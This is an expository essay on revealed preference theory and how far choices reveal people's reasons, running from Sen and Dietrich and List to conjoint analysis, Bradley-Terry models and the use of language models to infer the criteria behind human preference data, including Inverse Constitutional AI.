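To see why, suppose the analyst ranks *x* above *y* if the person picks *x* when only those two are on offer. This ranking would fail if it were circular, with *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*. But the person must pick something when offered all three. If they pick *x*, contraction consistency requires them to pick *x* over *z* as well, which contradicts ranking *z* above *x*. Picking *y* or *z* leads to a similar contradiction. So the ranking has no circles, and the person picks the highest-ranked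 option from any set. The analyst can give higher numbers to higher-ranked options, call the numbers utility and describe the person as maximising it.

That description implies very little about the person. It does not mean they consulted a ranking or enjoy one option much more than another. Someone who ranks flats by quiet and someone who ranks them by darkness may have identical rankings. Even the anti-rational agent from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument has the same ranking of choices as her rational twin. A behaviourist would say that "rational" and "anti-rational" are two descriptions of one pattern rather than rival theories, so an analyst who can't decide between them has missed nothing.

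Milton Friedman took a more moderate position in defending unrealistic models. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could work them out in his head. Nobody believes that he does this, but the hypothesis predicts his shots well. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave as if they calculated how to maximise their expected returns. He held that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain, and not separately by whether its assumptions are realistic. On this view, the billiard player may have thoughts about his shots, but the theory can predict the shots without referring to them.

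In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took a stricter view. They criticized neuroeconomics, which uses evidence from psychology and brain science to test economic models. They accepted psychology as a source of ideas, but argued that if a theory drawn from psychological or brain evidence predicts new choices, choice data can test it and the evidence that inspired it no longer matters. They called a new theory that predicts no new choices "vacuous". Their example was a person's aversion to risk, which they said no physical examination could measure and only choices reveal.

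### The guest and the last apple

This programme needs consistency conditions that an analyst can check against a record of choices. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that an analyst cannot make such a check without looking at something other than the choices. In his best-known example, a dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket, so she politely takes nothing. If there are two, she takes one.

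| In the basket | Her options | She chooses |
|---|---|---|
| One apple | nothing, apple *y* | nothing |
| Two apples | nothing, apple *y*, apple *z* | apple *y* |

She picks *y* from the larger set, so contraction consistency requires her to pick it from the smaller one. She doesn't, and no ranking of the three options fits both choices, even though her behaviour isn't confused.

One way to repair the theory is to describe the guest's options more fully. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts. She prefers taking one of two apples to taking nothing, and taking nothing to taking the last apple, so her choices are consistent. But the same repair works for anybody. If every change in what is on offer creates a new act, no act ever appears in two different sets, so even the most erratic choices satisfy the condition. The analyst therefore has to decide which differences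 between situations count. In the guest's case, the sensible way to decide is to use some idea of what she cares about.

Another case has the same form but a different explanation. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who chooses salmon when he thinks the restaurant offers only salmon and steak, but switches to steak when he learns that it also serves snails and frog's legs. He may infer from the frog's legs that the kitchen is good and that a steak would be safe there. The extra options have given him information, whereas the second apple made it polite for the guest to take the first.

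A behaviourist can reply that observing more choices would distinguish between these explanations. The host could leave the guest alone with the last apple, or someone could tell the diner that the chef is excellent and then give him the short menu. This is a good reply, and it is compatible with Gul and Pesendorfer's claim about evidence. But it gives up the idea that consistency can be judged from the record of choices alone, because somebody had to think of politeness as a possible reason before it made sense to leave the guest alone with the apple.

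Politeness is only one possible explanation. Dietrich and List discuss a version with a large, a medium and a small apple, in which the guest always avoids the largest on offer. Her choices could be explained equally well by a rule of good manners, a hope for the host's approval, or complicated preferences about apples in particular settings.

### Choices also depend on beliefs

Suppose the woman looking for a flat wants quiet, but chooses a flat beside a railway line because she read in an old listing that the line had closed. An analyst who assumes she knew about the trains will wrongly conclude that she doesn't mind noise. To infer her preference from her choice, the analyst needs to know what she believed.

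Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, says this argument from belief is one of the two that philosophers of economics most often make against the view that preferences are just patterns in choice behaviour. The other is that people normally cite a preference to explain a choice, but a preference could hardly cause choices if it were merely the pattern they form.

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders were right to want economics to be testable but mistook that requirement for a ban on referring to subjective states. The problem is especially clear in games, where theorists need to know how each player ranks the outcomes. Because the outcome depends on both players' moves, a player's move gives information about that ranking only in combination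 with what the player expected the opponent to do. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, goes further and argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if the analyst could take beliefs as given.

The usual answer is that beliefs affect choices too, so choices can reveal them. An analyst could offer the woman a small bet on whether trains still run past the window. If she bets that they don't, the analyst has learned what she believed without asking her. This method assumes, among other things, that the stake is too small to affect her choice of flat. It also requires someone to offer her the bet, which can't be done if the analyst has only a record of past choices.

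This matters in financial markets, as the economist Noah Smith discusses in a post on his blog Noahpinion, *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015). Share returns are slightly predictable over long periods, and economists disagree about whether this is because investors' tolerance of risk changes over time or because their expectations are not rational. In the standard equation, a share's price depends on how investors value a payoff multiplied by the payoff they expect, so prices alone can't show which has changed. Smith suggests asking investors what they expect. If their answers help to predict prices, someone could make money from the difference between the two explanations. He concedes that by 2015 psychology had made only modest contributions to economics, and that he could hardly think of any from neuroscience.

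Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that the standard economics that Gul and Pesendorfer defend has content that no general choice procedure could reveal, and that it already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices.

### Whether preferences are real

Hausman's objection leaves open whether the preferences and beliefs in economic theory are more than convenient fictions. Dietrich and List argue that they are real, and begin by separating two claims that behaviourists often treat as one: that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and that economic theories are only about choices. An economist could accept the first claim and reject the second, just as archaeologists dig up pots and pans to learn how people lived.

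In their positive argument, Dietrich and List argue that economics is a normal science. Researchers in any normal science, they say, provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories refer to, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Physicists took the Higgs boson seriously on these grounds long before anyone detected it. The best theories of decision-making refer to things that play the role of preferences and beliefs, so economists should provisionally accept preferences and beliefs as real. Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that neuroscience is the wrong level at which to explain economic behaviour, so they do not mean that economists should look for preferences and beliefs in the brain.

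Friedman would have rejected the second premise. He held that important theories usually rest on wildly inaccurate descriptions of reality. If so, a theory's good predictions are not evidence that the things it posits exist. Dietrich and List identify mental states partly by the role they play, such as moving someone to act. Clarke (2020) objects in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* that hypotheses about states identified this way reduce to hypotheses about how a person is disposed to respond to various inputs, which a behaviourist could accept.

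Even if the argument succeeds, it does little to recover reasons. Standard theories of choice contain preferences and beliefs, but not the considerations behind the preferences. So the argument would show that the woman really prefers flat A, but not whether she prefers it because it is quiet. To extend the argument to reasons, economists would need a successful theory that refers to them. Dietrich and List have proposed a candidate elsewhere.

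### Algorithms that learn from behaviour

The dispute also has practical consequences for software. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and has learned to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that the Doritos always disappear, so it fills the shelves with large bags. It has predicted the owner's eating correctly, but the owner is worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem because the designer wants to know about a mental state but has data only on behaviour, and needs a psychological theory to infer the mental state from the behaviour. More data of the same kind would improve only the prediction of what the owner eats.

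Kleinberg and colleagues' main real-world example is an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that orders posts in the Feed ranked posts lower if they came from friends of another race in the United States, or from Muslim friends of Hindu users in India, even after the auditors adjusted for users' interest in the content. Yet when surveyed, users seemed to value these posts as much as posts from friends in their own group. Kleinberg and colleagues blame automatic behaviour, since people scroll and click with little thought. They point out that the algorithm for suggesting new friends did not show the same pattern, and that people choose friends more deliberately. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

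A behaviourist has a good answer, which draws partly on a footnote in the paper where Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose "if they chose more deliberately and consciously". On this reading, preferences are still facts about choices, and the pantry's designers do not need to infer a mental state. They used the wrong choices, because they counted what the owner ate from an open bag and ignored the earlier decision to buy small ones. Gul and Pesendorfer have themselves treated temptation as part of a person's preferences, which they infer from choices between sets of options. Someone who chooses not to keep large bags in the house, knowing that they would finish them, reveals the temptation.

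This answer deals with much of the evidence, since the laboratory experiment also compares choices under different conditions. It explains less well why the deliberate choice should count for more. The owner chose the small bags in the shop and also chose to finish them at home, and the record doesn't show which choice reflects the real preference. Kleinberg and colleagues give the deliberate choice priority because of a view about what is good for people, but they acknowledge that automatic responses are sometimes better than deliberate ones.

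Even when a model is meant to copy an expert, its target can be what the expert would have done under different conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Hospitals want to know what the radiologist would have concluded when fresh, but the training data usually omit how long she had been working. A behaviourist could accept that goal and ask for the missing variable.

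### When the dispute matters

If two explanations agree on every choice a person could make in any circumstances, an analyst who only needs to predict choices can use either. Dietrich and List accept something close to this for the simplest case, where there is no risk and the choices are perfectly consistent. Exactly one ranking then fits the choices, and whether that ranking is a state of mind is mainly a metaphysical question. In other cases, they argue, explanations that match on choices can still differ in what the person experiences and would truthfully report. A strict behaviourist would exclude the report because it is not choice evidence. But answering a question is also something people do, and Smith finds it "a bit academic" whether survey answers count as choice data.

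When two explanations agree only on the choices observed so far, a behaviourist has as much reason as a mentalist to want to know which is right. The size rule and the quiet rule, for example, agree on the first four pairs of flats but lead to opposite choices on the fifth. The same problem arises with social media. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing clicks with more deliberate actions, such as reading to the end or writing a comment, to see how bias falls as people think more. But even the most deliberate of these actions may be partly automatic. Two models could fit all the observed actions equally well but disagree about what people would choose on careful reflection, because the bias levels off in one and keeps falling in the other. Choosing between them from the data requires some assumption about how automatic behaviour works.

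Friedman knew that if one hypothesis fits the available evidence, infinitely many others do too. One of his examples suggests how an "as if" theorist might choose among them. The leaves on a tree grow as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, but he preferred the explanation that leaves grow better where there is more sun, because it belongs to a theory that covers many other cases. By that standard, a true account of how someone chooses is worth having whenever it predicts choices that a summary of their past choices would get wrong.

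Nearly every real record is finite, so most disputes about people's reasons are of this second kind. The man who walks home through the park for trees or exercise has never had a route that offered one without the other, but the city might cut the trees down. If he then started going straight home, even a strict behaviourist would have to conclude that the trees had made a difference.

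## The view that well-designed choices reveal reasons

Cutting down the trees in the park would happen to test the man's reasons for walking there. Some researchers think analysts can plan such tests. They argue that an analyst can work out which considerations influenced someone, and how much each one counted, from a list of considerations that might matter and a set of choices that vary enough. Dietrich and List have developed this idea into a formal theory of reasons, and market researchers use a statistical version of it.

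### Dietrich and List's theory

Standard choice theory starts from a ranking of options and does not ask what the person sees in them. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, start from the properties of the options instead. They explain a choice in four steps:

1. The analyst lists the properties that might matter. Some belong to the option itself, such as being a large fruit. Some depend on what else is on offer, such as being the last apple in the basket. Others describe the whole situation, such as the presence of chocolate.
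2. In any given situation, only some of these properties motivate the person.
3. The person sees each option as a bundle of the motivating properties it has, and ignores its other properties.
4. The person takes the option whose bundle comes highest in a ranking of bundles. This ranking stays the same in every situation.

One of their characters, Polite Pauline, likes large fruit but cares more about not taking the last fruit of its kind. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple, because she ranks "small and polite" above "big". The same approach easily explains Sen's dinner guest, whose choices fit no ranking of the fruit itself.

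The analyst has to infer which properties motivate the person and how the person ranks bundles of those properties. Under Dietrich and List's test, a property is motivating if adding it to an option or removing it can change the choice in situations of the same kind. This is close to the test for an operative reason, and it works only if the analyst can offer options that differ in the relevant property. Choices between pairs of bundles then reveal the ranking, at least for bundles that are offered together.

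Choices can also show that the list of properties is too short. If two flats are equally large and quiet but the woman always takes the one with a balcony, no account based on size and quiet alone can explain her choices. A list can also be too permissive. If it includes properties such as "being this flat on this afternoon", it can fit any pattern of choices, just as redescribing the apples could make any guest look consistent. Dietrich and List therefore treat the list as an assumption that the analyst has to defend.

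In their 2013 paper, Dietrich and List show what can go wrong when some combinations of properties never occur. They imagine a market in which every car has exactly two of three features:

| Car | Fast | Big | Environmentally friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster Hummer | yes | yes | no |
| Sports Beetle | yes | no | yes |
| Family Hybrid | no | yes | yes |

A buyer may care about different features at different times. Her ranking of the cars may be consistent at each time, yet her rankings can together imply that she puts speed above size, size above the environment and the environment above speed. She doesn't have to resolve this cycle, because no car is only fast, only big or only environmentally friendly. If such cars existed, a buyer who cared about all three features would have to rank them, which would remove the cycle.

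Dietrich and List start from two axioms. The first is that people are indifferent between options that have the same motivating reasons. The second is that a new reason that applies to neither of two options does not change people's preference between them. Dietrich and List prove that if every possible combination of reasons belongs to some option, each person who satisfies these axioms has a single consistent ranking of combinations, which explains their preferences whatever reasons motivate them at the time.

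### Several explanations for the same choices

Even complete data on a person's choices can fit more than one explanation. Another of Dietrich and List's characters, Chocoholic Coco, takes a fruit at random unless the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit. If it does, the smell of chocolate makes him hungry and he takes the largest fruit. He may care about size only when he smells chocolate, or he may always care about both size and the presence of chocolate but rank all sizes equally when there is no chocolate. Both explanations lead to the same choices from every possible basket. Dietrich and List prove that any explanation in which a person's concerns change with the situation has an equivalent in which those concerns stay the same.

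Dietrich and List suggest three ways to choose between such explanations. The analyst can prefer properties that make an observable difference to choices, look for the simplest account, or use other evidence, such as what people say. Simplicity doesn't settle Coco's case, because the first explanation gives him fewer concerns at any one time, while the second gives him concerns that change less. As for what people say, Dietrich and List think people may know which properties they had in mind better than they know what brought those properties to mind.

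Sometimes choices determine part of an explanation and leave the rest open. In *Inferring Rationales from Choice*, Dutta and Horan (2013) study people who choose in two stages, discarding some options by one criterion and then picking from the rest by another. Suppose a man looking for a flat takes X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X when he sees them in pairs, and takes X when he sees all three. Z must beat X on the second criterion, because if it did so on the first, he would have discarded X when he saw all three. He must therefore have discarded Z at the first stage, where only Y could have beaten it. But X may beat Y at either stage. Dutta and Horan show that, in general, choices set a lower and an upper limit on what each criterion contains, and that several pairs of criteria usually fit within those limits.

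An analyst who allows enough criteria can explain any pattern of choices. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) explain a person's choices by several rankings, and require only that each choice be the best available option according to at least one of them. They prove that the number of rankings needed is always at most one fewer than the number of options, so nine are enough for ten options. To show this, we can pick an option *b* that the person does not choose when all the options are available. For each other option, we write a ranking with that option first and *b* second. If the person chooses something other than *b*, the ranking headed by that option explains the choice. If the person chooses *b*, at least one other option must be missing, and *b* is the best available option in the ranking headed by the missing one.

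An explanation that fits any behaviour provides no information about a person's reasons. Kalai and colleagues therefore look for the smallest number of rankings that can explain a person's choices, and treat explanations that use fewer rankings as more meaningful. As the number of options grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need the maximum number of rankings, so a pattern that needs only one or two is a significant finding.

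But the smallest set of rankings may have little to do with the person's reasons. It takes three rankings to explain the choices of a diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine if there are eight wines on the list, although the diner may make every choice simply because they think the cheapest wine is probably undrinkable. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their method is crude and agree with Sen that an analyst who knows about such motives should include them in the description of the options.

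### Conjoint analysis and correlated attributes

Schwarz regards Dietrich and List's theory as essentially multi-attribute utility theory with some added flexibility. In the simplest version of the older theory, each attribute has a numerical weight and an option's score is the weighted sum of its attributes. Market researchers estimate such weights by conjoint analysis, in which they describe imaginary products by a few attributes, vary the attributes systematically, and ask people to choose between the products or rate them. Economists use closely related discrete-choice models, which they also apply to real decisions such as how people travel to work. For two options, the most common of these models is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum as the score.

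For the flats, let *d₁* be the difference in size between A and B, *d₂* the difference in quiet, and *β₁* and *β₂* the weights. Then

$$s(A) - s(B) = \beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2$$

If the two attributes always move together, so that *d₁* and *d₂* both equal *d* in every pair, the right-hand side becomes (*β₁* + *β₂*)*d*, which is why the woman's first four choices revealed only the sum of the weights. Three ways of dividing a total of 2 give these chances of choosing A:

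| Weights on size and quiet | A is one point larger and one point quieter (1, 1) | A is one point larger and one point noisier (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Only the second comparison separates the three rows.

The general condition is that only all-zero weights make every pair a tie. (In linear algebra, the matrix of attribute differences must have full column rank.) The woman's first four pairs fail this condition because a weight of 1 on size and −1 on quiet also makes each of them a tie. An analyst can add any multiple of those weights to a solution without changing its predictions for those pairs. With *k* attributes, the condition requires at least *k* pairs. Each participant in the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues made twenty choices, thousands fewer than this minimum.

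Barely meeting the condition is not much better than failing it. If size and quiet vary equally across the pairs and have a correlation of 0.95, the analyst needs roughly 39 times as many choices to estimate the difference between the two weights as precisely as their sum. This assumes most choices are close to even. Conjoint researchers avoid the problem by using imaginary flats, whose attributes they can easily vary independently. This is often impossible with real flats.

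*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proposes a related measure called connectivity, which applies to any kind of scoring model. For any two candidate scoring rules, the analyst can divide how much they disagree on the pairs in the data by how much they disagree on the options where the rules will be used. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio. If it is zero, two rules can look identical in the data and still disagree in use. For weighted sums, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. That eigenvalue measures how much the attribute differences vary in the direction where they vary least. In a simple version for the flats, it is 0 for the first four pairs and 10 after adding pair 5.

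Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity in real data. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average score gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

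The two safety-focused datasets had the lowest connectivity and gave the least accurate models. SHP had the highest connectivity, but UltraFeedback gave more accurate models because it also produced wider gaps between scores. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so accuracy measures how well a model predicts those labels, not whether it captures the reasons behind people's choices.

Even with a perfect design, Bradley-Terry weights measure preferences only relative to the randomness in a person's choices. If one person's weights are half as large as another's, the first may care half as much or may be twice as erratic.

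Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, points out that in an additive model an analyst can double an attribute's weight and halve the values of its levels without changing any prediction. A flat's size rating is a given number, but the analyst has to estimate the value a person places on a price of $400. The data therefore can't separate how important price is from how bad a price of $400 seems.

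### Omitted attributes

An analyst can estimate weights only for the attributes on the list. Suppose the woman cares only about darkness, with a weight of 2, and each extra point of quiet comes with half a point more darkness. A model with only size and quiet will give quiet a weight of 1 and fit her choices perfectly. The balcony was easier to detect because it varied between flats that were otherwise equal.

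Varying quiet and darkness independently would reveal the mistake, but only if researchers think of darkness first. Using imaginary flats doesn't entirely remove the problem, because a person who reads that a flat is quiet may picture a dark room at the back of the building and respond to the darkness, even though the description never mentions it.

Data from ordinary use are also hard to interpret because people partly determine which options they see. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines the assumptions an analyst needs in order to treat associations in such data as causes. One is overlap, meaning that every kind of user has some chance of facing every relevant kind of option. The paper also warns that users' objectives can distort the results. For example, if programmers ask most of the questions about code and like short answers, a model that ignores who is asking may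 rate short answers to such questions as better for everyone. An analyst who knows each user's objectives can adjust for them, but a label that records only the preferred answer does not include them.

### Shortcuts and mixed groups

People often avoid weighing attributes against each other. Someone may choose the quieter flat every time and look at size only to break a tie. Dietrich and List can describe this rule directly, as a ranking in which any bundle with the more important property beats any bundle without it. A weighted sum can produce the same choices. If both attributes have whole-number scores from 0 to 10, a weight of 11 on quiet and 1 on size always favours the quieter flat, since one point of quiet outweighs the largest possible difference in size. But these weights wrongly imply that the person would accept a little more noise for enough extra space.

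A better design can distinguish between the two accounts. If one flat scores half a point higher on quiet and the other scores ten points higher on size, she will choose the larger flat if she uses the weighted sum and the quieter one if she uses the shortcut. Her choices between equally quiet flats will show whether she ignores size. Some surveys also ask people which attributes they ignored.

Inattention is harder to deal with if its strength can differ from pair to pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) writes the log-odds of choosing option *i* over option *j* as

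$$\ell_{ij} = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij}$$

where *v* is the value of an option, *β* is how much attention the person pays to the difference in value, and *η* is a default, a tendency to choose *i* whatever its value. For any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the data exactly. Suppose the woman takes the large noisy flat 88% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2. With full attention (*β* = 1), she may value it two points more than the small quiet one and have no default. Or she may value it one point less and have a default of 3, perhaps because it comes first in the listings.

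Shuffling the listings would expose that particular default. If the analyst can rule out all defaults, the choices show which flat she values more but not by how much, because a gap of two points with full attention produces the same choices as a gap of four with half attention. Neither more of the same comparisons nor a more flexible reward model would help.

Pooling the choices of different people creates another ambiguity. Suppose everyone in one group gives size and quiet weights of (1, 1), while half of another group has weights of (2, 0) and the other half (0, 2). Both groups choose A 88% of the time when it is a point better on both attributes, and 50% of the time when it is a point larger and a point noisier. An analyst who saw only those two pairs might wrongly conclude that everyone in the second group weighs size and quiet equally. A pair in which A is two points larger and one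 point noisier would separate the groups, because the first would choose A 73% of the time and the second 55%. Repeated choices by the same person would also help distinguish them.

What choices reveal also depends on how many options each question offers. Someone who likes one quiet flat more than most people do will probably like other quiet flats more too, so the values people place on different options are correlated. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that comparisons between two options cannot identify this correlation, but choices of the best of three can.

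### Interactions between attributes

A weighted sum assumes that an extra point of quiet is worth the same in a tiny flat as in a large one. Birnbaum tested an assumption of this kind in late 2020, before US regulators had authorised a COVID-19 vaccine. He asked 104 students how likely they would be to accept imaginary vaccines that differed in price, risk and effectiveness. The descriptions covered every combination of levels, including some that left out one or two of the attributes. If people average the attributes they see, these omissions allow an analyst to separate the weights from the values of the levels.

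A sum or an average with constant weights did not fit the students' ratings, because when one attribute was bad, the others made less difference. A low price, for example, did little to raise the rating of a vaccine that hardly worked. The model that fitted best gave extra weight to whichever attribute was worst. For a vaccine described by all three attributes, effectiveness had a weight of 0.17 if it was the best attribute, 0.38 if it was the middle one and 0.59 if it was the worst, so no single weight describes how much the students cared about it. The experiment shows that a careful design can detect interactions between attributes, but because the students rated vaccines rather than choosing between them, it doesn't show that choices would follow the same pattern.

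Dietrich and List's theory allows for interactions between properties because it ranks whole bundles of them, but the analyst therefore needs far more data. With ten properties that an option either has or lacks, an additive model needs ten weights, while a ranking of bundles has to cover 1,024 possible combinations. An analyst with a realistic number of observed choices has to assume that most interactions are absent or follow a simple pattern.

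### When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong

Analysts often fit a Bradley-Terry model without knowing whether its assumptions hold. Dietrich and List's example of three cars shows how they can fail. Suppose a buyer comparing two cars thinks only about the features that distinguish them. She could then prefer the Beetle to the Hybrid, the Hybrid to the Hummer and the Hummer to the Beetle. Suppose also she makes each of these choices 70% of the time.

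No set of scores can reproduce this circle. But if the data contain only the first two comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly. It then predicts that she would choose the Beetle over the Hummer 84% of the time, when she would actually do so 30% of the time. If all three comparisons are equally common in the data, the model gives the cars equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Her preferences are the same in both cases, and the predictions differ only because the analyst selected different pairs.

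Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predictions are closest to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The closest model is the true one if the assumptions hold. Otherwise, the scores are a compromise that depends partly on which pairs people compared.

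They checked this with artificial data. In one version the choices followed a Bradley-Terry model, and in the other they deviated from it, but that model was still the closest fit. After 131,072 comparisons, training had produced nearly the same scores in both versions. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first version and 6.6 in the second. More data could not eliminate the error in the second version, because no Bradley-Terry model could match those choices exactly.

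Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition that can help developers decide whether to trust a Bradley-Terry model. The model can represent the preferences exactly if, given the prompt, the process that produces the preferred answers is independent of the process that produces the rejected ones. They warn that the model may be wrong for data in which someone made the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. A designer may still want such pairs because the two answers differ in few respects, which makes it easier to see what a change does.

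The result also affects how to read an estimated weight. If people give extra weight to whatever is worst about a vaccine, the estimated weight on effectiveness will tend to be large in a survey where most of the vaccines hardly work, and smaller in one where most of them work well. Two analysts could therefore survey the same people, fit the same model and report different weights without either making a calculation error.

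## Language models that write out the criteria behind choices

Conjoint analysis needs a list of attributes before it can estimate their weights. A researcher can draw one up for flats or vaccines, but two chatbot answers may differ in tone, length, layout, accuracy and many other ways, and nobody knows in advance which of these mattered to the raters. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to look for the criteria in the choices and describe them in ordinary language.

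One of the two main methods, Inverse Constitutional AI, has a language model read pairs of answers and guess why people chose as they did. The other, What's In My Human Feedback, uses a statistical procedure to find how answers differ, and a language model only to name those differences.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a training method in which developers write a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this process. They started from judgements that people had already made and searched for principles that would reproduce them. In symbols, they look for

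$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

where *c* is a constitution, *p_o* stands for the original choices, and *p_M(c)* for the choices that a language model *M* makes when it follows *c*. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two are the same. The limit *n* on the number of principles, usually five, is there for the same reason that Kalai and colleagues counted rankings: with enough principles, a constitution could fit almost any choices.

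The algorithm has five steps:

1. **Generation.** A language model sees a pair of answers and which one the person chose, and proposes rules of up to ten words that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". One of the two standard prompts asks for rules that pick out bad answers, because a single prompt rarely produced rules of both kinds.
2. **Clustering.** A program groups rules with similar meanings.
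3. **Subsampling.** It keeps one rule from each group, at random.
4. **Testing.** A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair. It votes for one of the answers or marks the rule as not relevant.
5. **Filtering.** The program drops rules that do more harm than good, and rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top *n*.

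The method favours broad tendencies over considerations that are decisive but rare. Out of 100 pairs, a rule that predicts 40 correctly and 25 incorrectly scores 15, so it ranks above a rule that predicts 12 correctly and none incorrectly. A rule that applies to only eight pairs and predicts them all correctly is discarded. If a rater always rejects insulting answers but seldom sees one, the constitution will probably not mention insults.

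When Findeis and colleagues replaced the last two steps with a random selection of rules, agreement in one test fell from 87% to 52%, about the level of guessing. A language model can easily produce a plausible reason for a single choice, but most such reasons do not fit the rest of the data.

The researchers score a finished constitution by giving it to a language model and telling the model to choose at random if no rule applies. The model or procedure that turns principles into verdicts is called the executor. The score depends on the executor as well as the constitution, because different executors often reach different verdicts from the same principles.

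### Tests on known and reversed preferences

The table shows how often a language model agreed with the original choices, first without a constitution and then with one. The figures are averages over six runs. Findeis and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo for the synthetic data and GPT-4o for the rest.

| Data | Own judgement | With constitution | Separate test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, neutral rules | 37.8% | 86.7% | no |
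| Synthetic, ordinary rules | 100% | 92.2% | no |
| Synthetic, ordinary rules reversed | 0% | 84.4% | no |
| AlpacaEval, original labels | 72.6% | 68.5% | yes |
| AlpacaEval, flipped labels | 26.9% | 66.4% | yes |
| PRISM, group A | 58.3% | 77.2% | no |
| PRISM, group B | 57.1% | 61.5% | no |

The researchers knew the true criteria only in the synthetic data, because they had made those choices themselves. Each synthetic dataset had thirty pairs, ten for each of three rules. The neutral rules favoured cats over dogs, one colour over another, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The ordinary rules favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers.

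The constitutions often came close to the true rules, but they also contained others. One typical constitution for the neutral data included rules for cats, citrus flavours, and humorous scenes between pets and their owners, the last of which was not one of the three true rules. Average agreement was 75% when the algorithm was allowed three rules, the true number, and 87% when it was allowed five. The algorithm needed extra rules to have a good chance of covering the true ones, and a reader who did not already know the true rules could not have told which were extra.

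AlpacaEval is a set of 648 pairs of answers for which four people each chose the better one. In each run, Findeis and colleagues derived a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o matched the original labels slightly more often without the constitution. The researchers had expected little or no improvement, because developers had already trained the model on similar human preferences. The result is hard to interpret because a model that relied on this training instead of the principles would also have scored well.

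Flipping every label removes that difficulty, because the model's own preferences now lead it to the wrong answer. A constitution raised agreement from 27% to 66%, so it must have given the model some information. But reversing GPT-4o's choice on every pair would have achieved 72%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles opposed to a model's biases may bring out an "opposite persona", which also reverses its preferences on pairs the principles do not cover. The model may therefore have learned little more from the constitution than to pick the worse answer. In a larger test with 324 unseen pairs, agreement was 61% with a constitution and 34% without.

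### Explaining the choices of groups

PRISM is a collection of conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. Its creators had reported that people born in one region (group A) ranked Mistral-7b unusually high and that people born in another (group B) ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. They gave no concrete explanation. Findeis and colleagues generated constitutions for each group, using 30 pairs of answers in which someone in group A had preferred Mistral's and 80 in which someone in group B had rejected Llama's. Group A's constitutions favoured concise answers, while group B's often favoured more detailed descriptions. Neither group's constitutions predicted the other group's choices well. Group B's matched 50% of group A's choices, and group A's matched 38% of group B's.

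The researchers had too few pairs for a separate test set, which they considered acceptable because they wanted to describe the data, not predict new choices. The selection of pairs is a more serious problem. Mistral's answer always wins in the first set, so any trait that usually distinguishes its answers from other models' will fit the choices. If Mistral tends to write short answers, a rule favouring concise answers will fit even if group A liked Mistral for some other reason, just as cup colour predicted the preference for coffee. An analyst would also need pairs in which group A rejected Mistral or chose between two other models to find out whether conciseness mattered to them.

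The same paper includes an even smaller study of two visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. One had made nine choices and the other twelve. For the visitor with twelve, the model matched ten choices without a personal constitution and about eleven with one. A rule in one of the constitutions favoured giving context about the word "plagiarism", which is very unlikely to be anyone's general criterion.

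### Many constitutions for the same choices

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that when one constitution performs well, others usually do too. They call this the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used in 2001 for cases where many models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

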